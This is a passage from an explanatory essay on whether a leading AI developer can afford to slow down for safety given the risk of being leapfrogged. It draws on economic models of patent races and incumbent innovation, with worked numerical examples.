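# The fear of being leapfrogged in AI: trailing developers, new paradigms and efficiency breakthroughs

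## What leapfrogging means and why an AI leader would fear it

In economics, leapfrogging means that a latecomer overtakes a leader by skipping the stages the leader went through. Countries with few telephone lines adopted mobile phones without first laying copper wire to every house, and young firms with a radical invention have sometimes displaced a dominant company that was still improving the old product. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually comes up as a worry that a developer behind the most advanced ones, perhaps one they have never heard of, will overtake them with a cheaper method or a new kind of system.

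The fear of being leapfrogged might keep an AI developer from slowing down at all, even with a wide lead. Many people have hoped that a developer well ahead of its rivals would have time to be cautious. With a year's lead, it could spend six months testing a new model, or move half its researchers to safety work, and still finish first. But if a rival can jump the whole gap at once, a year's lead may give the developer much less than a year to spare, and it has some of the same reason to hurry as one that is level with its rivals.

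### The terms

The *leader* here is the developer, whether a company or a country, with the most capable systems. A *follower* is any developer behind it.

- A *lead* is how far ahead the leader is, counted in months: the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, reported in October that the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) scored on cybersecurity about where the top closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. In that field, then, the closed developers had a lead of six to seven months.
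- *Catch-up time* is how long a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. It can be longer or shorter than the lead. A follower with few chips might need a year to repeat six months of the leader's work, while one that can copy finished methods might need three months.
- *Catching up* means closing the gap along the leader's own path, as when a company trains the same kind of model on more chips and reaches the scores the leader had last spring.
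- *Leapfrogging* means passing the leader by a different or much better method, without first covering the ground the leader covered. A laboratory that had never trained a giant language model, and whose new sort of system beat the best of them anyway, would have leapfrogged the field.
- A *jump* is the one-off gain that a new method gives, counted in months of the leader's ordinary progress. If the leader normally gains a point and a half a month on some test, and a new method adds nine points at a stroke, the jump is six months.
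- *Diffusion* is the spread of the leader's knowledge to followers through papers, staff moves, products, theft or imitation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, that built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the leaders' own models.
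- *Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and an *efficiency breakthrough* is a method that reaches the same capability with much less of it. After a 3x breakthrough, a training run that used to occupy 30,000 chips for a season would occupy 10,000.
- A *paradigm* is the basic recipe for building capable systems. Today's recipe is a large neural network trained on text and then by reinforcement learning. A system that went on learning from its own experience, with no giant training run behind it, might count as a new one.

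Diffusion can erase a leader's advantage, but a follower who only copies can at best draw level. Leapfrogging means overtaking the leader, and for that a follower needs something the leader lacks. People often confuse the two because both hurt the leader.

### How developers build today's systems, and why everyone counts chips

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and code, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares this to a guessing game in which a network that is seldom surprised by the right answer has absorbed more of the patterns in its data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracks its models' average surprise on a logarithmic scale. By Parekh's reading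 of the company's chart, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra this autumn. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. OpenAI's September model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists both stages among the company's "big bets", along with alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend.

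Both stages use a lot of compute, as do running the finished model for customers and the experiments researchers use to decide what to try next. Compute is also the one ingredient outsiders can count, because chips appear in shipping records and have to be housed somewhere. A company's unpublished ideas can't be measured this way, and they can leak. Compute is therefore the usual measure of who has the advantage. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

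They also report that new capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If additions keep growing at that rate, about three-fifths of all the capacity ever installed was added in the last twelve months. A company that stopped buying chips for a year would end up with two-fifths of its former share of the world's stock. A lead in compute therefore depends mostly on recent orders and has to be constantly renewed. An efficiency breakthrough also threatens that lead, because it lets a company with fewer chips do what used to take many. This was the fear behind the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

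### Who leads in December 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient way to see which AI model leads. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, so models from different years can be compared even when older tests have become too easy to distinguish them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set the record at 174, passing the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

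Anthropic soon lost its sole lead. By 19 November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on the index, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, and a week later Parekh put both at about 174. Among the other companies with recent scores, Google is the closest. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which Mantell and Stewart called the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Google has since released a larger model, Gemini 4 Neon.

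Eight points is worth roughly five months of progress, by a crude conversion. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, has 150. Going from there to 174 took fifteen months, or about 1.6 points a month. Epoch also revises its scores, and the revisions are not tiny compared with the gaps. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and by November Epoch had it at 169. A difference of two or three points between rivals probably doesn't mean much.

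The ranking also depends on the test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra trails by three points on another composite score, from the firm Artificial Analysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but rates it poor at software engineering. Lee found a similar split one generation earlier, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic ahead in software. A leading model is also only ahead relative to other models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

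These comparisons cover only models that the public can use, and the companies' unreleased models could rank differently. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased internal model at about 0.73, better than anything on sale, and other companies presumably have their own. Scores can't be compared across companies, because each company measures surprise on its own data.

On the public evidence, no company has a wide lead. The closest case in Epoch's record is GPT-4, which stayed on top for roughly a year after March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company far enough ahead to choose to slow down is partly hypothetical for now. The idea still matters because the gap between American and Chinese developers is wider than the gap between the top American companies, and because AI that does AI research might turn a small lead into a large one. Bogaart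 and colleagues mention that last possibility and note that Fable 5.2 came in above the recent trend, though they add that it is a single data point.

### The argument against slowing down

Spelled out, the case that a leader should keep running has five premises.

1. A follower could find a method that overtakes the leader.
2. The leader might adopt that method too slowly to keep its place.
3. The leader cannot rule this out by watching its rivals.
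4. Being overtaken would cost the leader dearly.
5. Going faster lowers the danger better than the other responses open to the leader.

The conclusion is that even a wide lead gives no room to slow down.

Premise 1 is easy to accept as a possibility, but it proves little by itself. The leader has more chips and can also use a new method once it learns of it, so a discovery that both sides adopt at once leaves them in the same order as before. That is why the argument needs premise 2. It needs premise 3 because a leader that could see every serious rival might relax until one came close, and then speed up. The leader can form some idea of how many chips a known competitor has, but it is harder to learn about a good idea that a researcher has at a company the leader has never heard of.

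Arithmetic shows what slowing down would cost. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and spends six months on safety while the follower keeps moving at the leader's normal pace. The lead shrinks to six months. Now the follower finds a method worth eight months and keeps it to itself. It comes out two months in front, where without the pause it would still have been four months behind. But if the method is worth four months, the leader stays ahead whether it paused or not, and if it is worth fifteen, the leader loses either way. With a lead of *L* months and a pause of *s* months, the pause changes the result only when the jump *J* falls in between:

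*L* − *s* < *J* < *L*

A leader deciding whether to pause should consider the likelihood of a jump that would overtake it only if it paused, rather than the overall size of the threat. It should multiply that likelihood by the harm of being overtaken and weigh the result against the safety gained by pausing. If a leader six months ahead pauses for six months, the relevant jumps are those worth zero to six months of progress, which include modest improvements. For a leader two years ahead, they are those worth eighteen to twenty-four months. The word "even" in the conclusion is therefore justified only if very large jumps are nearly as common as small ones, or if losing would be so bad that a remote chance of it is enough.

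That cost depends on what one expects AI to become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects AI systems to eventually do most of the research that improves AI. Progress would then compound, and any gap between first and second would keep growing. Whoever crossed that threshold first, even by a little, could never be caught and could use the advantage to build weapons that neutralise every opponent. The paper quotes an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, which claimed that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If this camp is right, the case for premise 4 is overwhelming.

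The fear of being leapfrogged is much weaker in the "replacement" camp, whose members expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without overturning the economic and political order. In their view, being overtaken means losing customers and perhaps a good deal of national income, but the loser can try again. The "extinction" camp mostly agrees with the first camp about the pace but doubts that anyone would control what the winner built. Its members see no value in winning, and think a leader who races to avoid losing has misjudged the main danger.

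The dominance view also limits when a leader has reason to fear being leapfrogged. If gaps really do widen by themselves past the threshold, a leader who has crossed it is safe, or nearly safe. The fear makes most sense just before the threshold, when a rival can still overtake the leader and the loss would be permanent.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes a similar argument that governments use against regulation. Abiri calls the belief that moving faster makes a country more secure than safety oversight could the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief tacitly assumes, among other things, that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread like other software and that leads disappear within months, so a country that gave up its safeguards has little to show for it.

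Abiri's evidence that leads are fragile is a good reply to someone who wants to race to build a lasting lead. It works less well against the fear of being leapfrogged, which starts from the same observation. A leader could accept all of the evidence and decide that it must race harder to keep its position. Followers who close a gap quickly have also shown that diffusion is fast, but they have not yet shown that anyone can overtake the leader.

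### What a leader should do and what leaders do

All five premises belong to an argument about what a leader *should* do. Whether leaders race *because* of that argument is a separate question. A company might sincerely fear an unknown challenger and be wrong about the odds, or wrong that speed helps. Another might cite the danger of being overtaken when its real reasons are commercial. Those reasons are large enough to explain racing on their own, since Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Abiri similarly suspects that the case against regulation survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

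Why AI leaders race and whether they are right to do so are separate questions that need different evidence. Leaders' statements help answer the first, but what they did when a rival surprised them is more useful. The second depends on how often new methods have overturned a lead, how fast leaders adopted those methods, and whether hurrying made any difference. Bad motives would not make the argument for racing unsound, and a leader's sincere alarm is weak evidence for it.

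## When a leader in a race can afford to slow down

Calculations of how long a leader can pause assume that the follower keeps moving whatever happens. But research costs money every month, and a follower whose prospects are poor enough will stop funding it. A leader whose rivals have all given up can go as slowly as it likes. How much a lead allows a developer to slow down therefore depends on when its followers would give up, a question economists were already studying in the 1980s.

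They mostly studied patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it earns anything. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) presents three small models of such a race, each with two equally capable firms. At every point each firm does what is best for it given what the other will do, and it ignores threats that the other would not carry out, such as a follower's vow to do research at a loss for ever. Economists call it preemption when a lead makes the follower give up. The models differ in whether the follower has any way past the leader. The paper uses "leapfrogging" for any case in which the follower becomes the likelier winner, even if it merely works faster along the same path.

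### A head start nobody can make up

In the simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery in the coming month depends only on its research experience, which builds up at a fixed speed regardless of spending. If firm A starts a month before firm B and keeps working, it stays a month ahead. B can never become the favourite, though it might still win because discovery is partly luck.

The patent is valuable enough to make research worthwhile for one firm working alone, but not for two firms that both keep going until one succeeds. Under those conditions, B quits at once, however short A's head start is.

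Both firms lose money at first, because a beginner's monthly chance of a discovery is worth less than a month of research costs. If both carried on anyway, A would eventually have enough experience for research to be profitable even against an active rival, and from then on nothing could force it out. B would still be a month short of that point, would expect to lose money by staying, and would leave. Both firms can work this out on the first day. B expects a long stretch of losses followed by an exit, so it never starts.

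Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, after the mathematicians' symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. B quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as A's.

This is only limited reassurance for a leader that wants to pause. B stays out because A would keep working and because, in the model, a firm that has stopped cannot return. If B could return whenever A paused, a one-month lead would let A pause for about a month.

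### A lucky first breakthrough

The next model divides the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as the basic idea for a product, before it can start on a design to patent. Luck decides which firm finishes the first stage sooner, so a less experienced firm may overtake its rival, and the old leader may then be the one to quit.

An example with invented numbers shows why a follower stays in the race. The patent is worth 100 and the interest rate is 5% a year. A firm spends 5 a year in either stage, and succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year in the first stage and 0.2 a year in the second. By the paper's formulas, a firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of 60, and a firm that shares it with a rival expects 33.

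Once one firm has made the preliminary invention, the other can at best reach a second stage that both firms share. The chance of reaching it is worth 0.1 × 33, or 3.3 a year, which is less than the cost of 5, so the trailing firm quits. While both firms are still in the first stage, each has a chance at the full 60, worth 6 a year, so both stay. They stay even though one will quit at the first breakthrough and both would lose money if neither ever quit.

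When experience also counts in the first stage, the follower gains more from making the preliminary invention early. If it does, the old leader gives up and the follower has no competitor. If the follower succeeds late, the old leader is close enough to its own breakthrough to keep going, so the follower's success is worth much less. Depending on the costs, a follower may quit at the start, compete until a certain date and then quit, or stay throughout.

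This is the closest of the 1983 models to what AI developers fear, a rival that gets a crucial idea first. The leader is vulnerable while it is still looking for that idea, and much safer once it has the idea and only has to carry it out.

### Rivals who see each other late

The last model removes luck from research and lets a follower catch up unseen, because each firm learns what the other did only when a period is over. A firm needs a fixed number of steps to get the patent. In each period it can do nothing, go slowly (one step, at cost *c*₁) or go fast (two steps, at cost *c*₂). Going fast costs more than twice as much as going slowly, so a firm with no rival always goes slowly. If both firms reach the end in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they tie exactly, each has an even chance of winning.

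If the firms are level and not too far from the end, both go at full speed. If the follower is one step behind and not too far from the end, both act unpredictably, with the leader sometimes going fast and sometimes slowly, and the follower sometimes going at full speed and sometimes quitting. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader drops to the slow pace.

The second step of lead makes such a difference because the leader notices a follower's sprint only after a delay. A follower that sprints while the leader walks gains one step a period. It can draw level before the leader notices if it starts one step behind, but if it starts two behind, it would still be trailing when the leader found out and could respond.

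In an example where the prize *V* is 20, slow effort costs 1 and fast effort costs 3, the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure to go slow, the follower would go fast, tie, and get a half chance of winning 20 at a cost of 3. If the leader were sure to go fast, the follower would drop out, and the leader's extra effort would be wasted. Neither firm can stick to one choice, so each has to randomize with probabilities that leave the other indifferent.

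Let *f* be the probability that the leader goes fast. Quitting is worth zero to the follower. Sprinting costs 3 and pays off only if the leader happens to go slowly, so the two are equally good when

(1 − *f*) × 20/2 − 3 = 0

which gives *f* = 0.7. With a prize of 40, the same equation has 40/2 in place of 20/2, and *f* rises to 0.85. In general, *f* = 1 − *c*₂/(*V*/2).

In equilibrium, the follower quits just often enough to make the leader indifferent between going fast and going slowly. Going fast guarantees the leader 20 − 3 = 17. Going slowly gives it 19 if the follower quits and an average of 9 if the follower sprints. These are equal when the follower quits with probability 0.8. The follower draws level only when the leader goes slowly (probability 0.3) and it sprints (probability 0.2), which happens 6% of the time, and it wins 3% of the time. The leader therefore has a 97% chance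 of winning, but it still has to go fast 70% of the time, because the follower would sprint if it knew the leader would go slowly.

With the prize of 40, the follower quits with probability 0.9. This conflicts with the paper's remark that a larger prize also raises the follower's expected effort. One step from the end, a larger prize lowers that effort, because a leader with more to lose stays alert even if it is challenged less often. A larger prize does, however, lengthen the part of the race in which a follower one step behind competes. The table gives the probability that a leader one step ahead goes fast, calculated with the same costs.

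| Steps the leader still needs | Prize of 20 | Prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.73 |

With six steps left and a prize of 20, a follower only one step behind quits. If it caught up, it would have to keep the fast pace for three more periods, at a cost of 9, for an even chance of winning the 20. That is an expected gain of 1, less than the 3 it would cost to sprint and catch up. The leader can relax early in the race but has to hurry near the end, when the follower's remaining costs are small compared with the prize.

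The leader can slow down only because a follower that has fallen further back normally gives up. Suppose a leader has four steps to go and a two-step lead. Alone, it can take one step per period and finish at a cost of 4. If the follower kept sprinting at two steps per period, it would finish in three periods, and the leader would have to sprint twice, at a cost of 6, to be sure of winning. No sensible follower in this model would do that, since it would spend 9 with no hope of the patent. A follower stays in the race only if it has a real chance of overtaking, which it gets here from the delay before the leader sees its progress. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the delay, the gap at which the follower still competes also halves, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the follower quit. Later models of AI races, in which rivals hide how capable their systems are,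 build on the same point.

### Races with luck at every step

These models produce all-or-nothing behaviour partly because they contain so little luck. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) has none, and the eventual winner often acts exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a race with two stages.

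An earlier version of the work, Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives numbers for a race won by the first firm to complete a set number of stages. A firm's effort is the rate at which it can expect to finish its current stage, and effort gets more expensive as the firm makes more of it. The table shows a leader with one stage to go and measures effort as a fraction of the prize. Vickers gives the 80%, and the 94% follows from the same figures.

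| Stages the rival still needs | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

In this model, the follower never quite quits, but its effort fades. The leader slows down too, and when it is two stages ahead it makes about a quarter of the effort it would make in a tied race. This is probably more realistic than a model in which the rival quits suddenly. It is also the clearest version of the hopeful view about AI, in which a leader with a wide lead slows down.

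How hard a leader works depends more on how close its rival is than on how close the leader is to the finish. Against a rival with three stages left, a leader with two stages left works harder (0.31) than a leader with one stage left (0.17).

The race to sequence the human genome, discussed in Doraszelski (2003), is a counterexample to the hopeful view that a leader can afford to slow down. Celera Genomics started as the underdog against the publicly funded Human Genome Project and, by Doraszelski's account, beat it to a draft in 2000. In the multistage models, the laggard gives way to the leader, so Celera should have faded. Doraszelski therefore built a model in which, under some conditions, the firm behind works harder to catch up. But one race can't refute a theory about averages, since a rival with a 6% chance of winning will sometimes win.

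The case for a leader slowing down is weaker still if the race has no finishing line. In Hörner (2004), *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, two firms innovate indefinitely, and how well each is doing depends on how many innovations it is ahead or behind. Competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are close. A firm invests when it is behind, to regain the lead and keep the gap from becoming permanent, and also when it is comfortably ahead, to put itself out of reach. A leader with a good lead may therefore use it to finish off the rival rather than to be more cautious.

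### Why a follower bets on something different

The models so far cover how hard firms work. Firms also choose what to work on, and a follower has reason to choose differently from the leader. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Similarly, a football team losing by a goal in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, by Cabral and Anderson, reaches a similar result for patient players, who take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead.

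A follower can benefit from taking a different approach from the leader's, even when that approach isn't riskier in itself. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) imagines two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each with a fixed budget and a choice between two ceramics. If both pick the same material, it works for both or for neither, so the gap between them can't change. Suppose one material succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%, and the leader picks the better one. A follower that picks the other closes the gap by a step 22.5% of the time, when its material works and the leader's doesn't, and falls a further step behind 27.5% of the time.

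So the follower gives up some expected progress in exchange for a chance to move up, while the leader would like to copy whatever the follower does. In equilibrium both firms choose between the paths at random, but the leader is more likely to take the better path and the follower the worse one, so the gap widens on average. This result holds when the leader is well ahead and the two paths are almost equally good. If one path is much better, both firms take it.

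When a trailing AI developer tries an unusual method, the method may be promising, but a follower would have a reason to try it even if it were slightly inferior. The leader may also be judging the odds correctly when it declines to follow. Still, followers explore the methods that could produce a surprise, which gives some support to the premise that a follower could find a method to overtake the leader.

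Cabral also compares the problem with yacht racing. In a two-boat race, the leader "covers" the other boat by copying its every turn, so that any shift in the wind helps or hurts both. A leader with several boats behind it can't cover them all. Cabral suspects that the same is true of research, and in AI several developers trail the leader.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), named after the long, desperate throw in American football, models how long a follower keeps gambling. Each firm can make steady progress or take a gamble with an uncertain result. In the basic model, only the firm in front can win the prize at any given moment. If both firms played safe, the follower would keep paying to compete but never catch up. A follower that stays in the race therefore always gambles, no matter how poor the gamble is on average, and it quits once it has fallen far enough behind. Without the option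 to gamble, the follower quits when the leader has even the smallest lead, as in the 1983 model where nobody can catch up.

In Liu's model, the gap at which the follower quits grows without limit as the prize grows. In the model with delayed observation, by contrast, a follower two steps behind quits whatever the patent is worth. The difference matters a great deal for AI, where some people expect the prize to be enormous. Liu's version seems more realistic, because long shots are always available in research. If the risky option is somewhat better on average than steady progress, the leader in Liu's model also gambles when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to make it quit.

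In Andrews, *Two Ways to the Top*, followers can pursue conventional innovations or "crazy" long shots. When the long shots get cheaper, followers far behind work harder, but followers close behind ease off because falling far back is less disastrous. A leader with a narrow lead might welcome this, while a leader with a wide one would find its distant rivals harder to stay ahead of.

### Which assumptions fit AI

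Preemption works only if the follower would rather quit than keep losing. That condition is easily met in a patent race, because the loser gets nothing. AI companies, however, sell their models while they race. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues, and neither needs to be the only winner to earn money. Those revenues may not cover the cost of staying near the front, but a firm that expects to earn something from second place will stay in the race from a worse position than one that expects nothing.

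Liu calculates how large a second prize must be to keep the follower from quitting. Suppose the contest ends when either firm succeeds, which the leader does at a rate of 0.3 a year and the follower at 0.1. Research costs each firm 10 a year, the winner gets 60, and the loser gets a smaller prize if it is still in the contest. The follower's chance of winning is worth 6 a year (0.1 × 60). A second prize of 14, less than a quarter of the first, adds 4.2 a year (0.3 × 14). The total exceeds the cost of research, so the follower never quits, however far behind it falls.

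A government that sees AI as a question of national security might keep funding a trailing developer that no investor would back. Suppose that in Vickers's race the state pays the follower to keep up the effort it would make in a level race, 0.67, however far behind it is. The best effort for a leader with one stage to go and a two-stage lead is then 0.38, compared with 0.17 against a follower without state funding, and the leader's chance of winning drops from 94% to 82%.

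The leader still cuts its effort in that case, from 0.67 to 0.38, so a lead has some value even against a rival that will never give up. But the leader works more than twice as hard as it would if the follower gave up. This case is the more relevant one if American developers are counting on their lead over China to give them time, and it would apply even if Chinese developers were not close behind.

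The simplest 1983 model, in which the leader's head start is permanent, also describes AI poorly. In that model, experience never loses its value and nobody can speed up. AI developers can speed up by buying more chips, and because most of the world's compute is recent, a rich latecomer can make up for years of missed purchases. Followers also get much of the leader's experience for free through diffusion. Both effects make it cheaper to stay close behind the leader, where a lucky idea is worth the most.

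The AI race may also have no finish line. The "dominance" camp expects one, a threshold past which nobody can catch the winner. If that is right, the patent-race models apply fairly well, including their result that a developer with a narrow lead has the most reason to hurry when the end is near. If there is no such threshold, Hörner's model of an endless race is the better guide, and in it a developer with a comfortable lead has no particular reason to slow down.

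*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which shares an author with the 1983 paper, models a race with AI in mind. Two firms advance at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has, but a rival that continues reduces those earnings. Every advance at the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms. Neither firm can jump ahead in this model, so it isolates the effect of rivalry without leapfrogging.

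In one of the paper's examples, the two firms divide a market according to how advanced their systems are. With the values used for one of the charts, a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two firms that stayed level with each other could go on to about 3.5. A firm far ahead already has nearly all the customers, so another advance brings it little, whereas a firm level with its rival can still win a large share. Here, a wide lead over a stationary rival slows the leader even though the race has no finishing line and no patent.

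That result assumes that each firm sees at once when the other has stopped. If a firm's decision to stop takes time to detect, its rival keeps advancing in the meantime, and if the delay is long enough, neither firm ever stops. In the paper's numerical example, the delay has to be about fifteen times as long as the disaster would take to arrive on average. Doubt about the rival's intentions can have the same effect under less extreme conditions. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would not stop under any circumstances, both race until the disaster happens, even though each would have stopped if it could have relied on the other to do the same.

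## Why a leader may be slow to adopt a better method

A follower that finds a better method overtakes the leader only if the leader is slow to adopt it. Sometimes the leader doesn't know the method exists, but companies have also known about a better method for years without using it. The best-known case in AI is Google. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017, and the company had its own chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Whether today's leaders would make the same mistake depends on why Google made it. Economists and business scholars have several explanations for this kind of slowness, and some fit a company like Google much better than one whose main business is AI.

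### Profits from the old product

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the simplest explanation in 1962. A monopolist that introduces something better loses its profit from the old version, so it gains only the difference between the two, while a newcomer gains the full profit from the new one. Economists call this the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the research that followed, much of which concerns what the monopolist expects to happen if it does nothing.

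Suppose a product sells 100 − *p* units a year at a price of *p* dollars, and a monopolist makes it for $60 a unit. The monopolist makes the most profit by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. If a new process cuts the cost to $40 a unit, it would charge $70, sell 30 units and earn $900, a gain of $500. Now suppose instead that many firms make the product for $60 a unit, and competition has pushed the price down to $60, so none of them makes a profit. If one of them invents the new process, it can charge just under $60, sell 40 units and earn about $800. It gains about $300 more than the monopolist would, so it has more reason to invent the process.

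Arrow's monopolist is safe from competition even if it never invents anything. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when an outsider wants the same patent. An outsider that gets the patent undercuts the monopolist, earns $800 a year and leaves the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist earns $900 a year if it gets the patent, so it will pay more than the outsider can afford. It invents first and stays a monopolist, because one seller can earn more than two that compete.

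| Situation | Monopolist's yearly gain from inventing | Newcomer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will invent if the monopolist doesn't (Arrow) | $500 | $800 |
| The newcomer will invent if the monopolist doesn't (Gilbert and Newbery) | $900 | $800 |

This result holds only if the firm that spends the most is almost certain to get the patent. It also depends on the size of the improvement. If the new process cut the cost to $10, its owner's most profitable price would be $55, which is below the old cost of $60. The old process would then be worthless, and whoever owned the patent would earn $2,025, so the monopolist and the outsider would bid the same amount.

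In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 version of this case, research spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery each month but doesn't guarantee it. An outsider that makes the $10 discovery a year sooner gains $2,025. The monopolist gains only $1,625, because it would have earned $400 from the old process that year anyway. It therefore spends less on research than the outsider and is less likely to make the discovery first. Reinganum found the same pattern in a 1985 model with many challengers and a series of such discoveries, where the current leader always invests less than each challenger.

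Luck in research doesn't always make the monopolist slower. Gilbert found plausible examples in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate when the old technology is still a good substitute for the new one. So leaders have good reason to pursue modest improvements quickly, but may be slow to pursue a method that makes everything they sell obsolete.

A rival could overtake a developer with a wide lead only by making a large jump, and the replacement effect is strongest for large jumps. A wide lead also makes a developer more like a monopolist, with more profit to protect. So although the lead gives the developer time to slow down, it may also make the developer slower to change its methods.

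### Disk drives

The most famous explanation in business is Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) starts from the hard disk industry, where leading companies kept losing their position as drives got smaller. Each new size was worse than the old one by the standards of the leaders' best customers, but it was simpler, cheaper or more convenient, and it sold first to people the leaders cared little about. The leaders could have made the new drives, but they listened to their customers and kept improving the old ones until the small drives were good enough for everybody.

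MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* checks this account against 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples. The researchers interviewed at least one expert on each case and didn't mention the theory until the end. They looked for four things: the leaders were improving their product, the product had outrun what customers needed, the leaders were able to respond, and they floundered anyway. Only seven cases had all four, which is a poor result for cases chosen to illustrate the theory. In 60 cases the experts didn't think the product had outrun customers' needs, in 30 they thought the leaders couldn't have responded, and in 29 the leaders had kept their place.

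Christensen also made at least one bad forecast about disk drives, the industry he studied. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers who stuck with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to newcomers selling 1.8-inch ones. But the 2.5-inch drive survived and the 1.8-inch drive disappeared.

Leading disk drive makers were nonetheless slow to adopt new drive sizes. Igami (2013), an early version of a study published in 2017, tracks the industry through five drive sizes and finds that only about half of the established firms ever adopted the next size, about two years behind the newcomers. Igami then focuses on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998, and estimates a model in which each firm decides every year whether to quit, carry on as before or adopt the new drive.

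In the model, as in the data, newcomers adopted sooner. Igami measured the gap as the share of newcomers that had adopted minus the share of established firms that had, averaged over the early years. Igami then reran the model with one influence removed at a time. To remove the replacement effect, for example, he split each established firm into two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other free to sell new ones.

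| Simulated history | Gap between newcomers and established firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Established firms have no old profits to protect | 5.3 |
| Firms don't try to get in ahead of rivals | 16.5 |
| Both kinds of firm face the same cost of adopting | 51.7 |

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimates that protecting old profits accounts for at least 57% of the delay among established firms in the industry it covers. At the same time, the same firms wanted to forestall rivals, as Gilbert and Newbery argued, and would have been slower still without that motive.

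Established firms also adopted at a lower estimated cost, 1.99 against 4.60 for newcomers. These estimates don't rule out the common idea that old companies are too rigid to change, because the newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, most of which they could recover by selling the business for 4.00. If the remaining 0.60 is the true cost of the innovation, newcomers were the better innovators.

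A firm that delayed could also end up never adopting. In Igami's model, an established firm's chance of adopting 3.5-inch drives rose to 37% a year in 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and it no longer paid for another to join them.

### When experience stops helping

Leaders may also be slow because they are good at the old method. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described how this can happen with what they called architectural innovation, in which the parts of a product stay much the same but fit together in a new way. An established company has built its teams and habits around the old arrangement, so it can understand every part and still misjudge how the parts work together in the new one.

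Henderson's evidence came from photolithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. *The Other Disruption* (2017) describes how the industry's machines improved steadily but also went through four waves of disruption, each changing how firms put the machines together. Prices stayed stable throughout, which doesn't fit Christensen's account of newcomers entering with cheap products at the bottom of the market.

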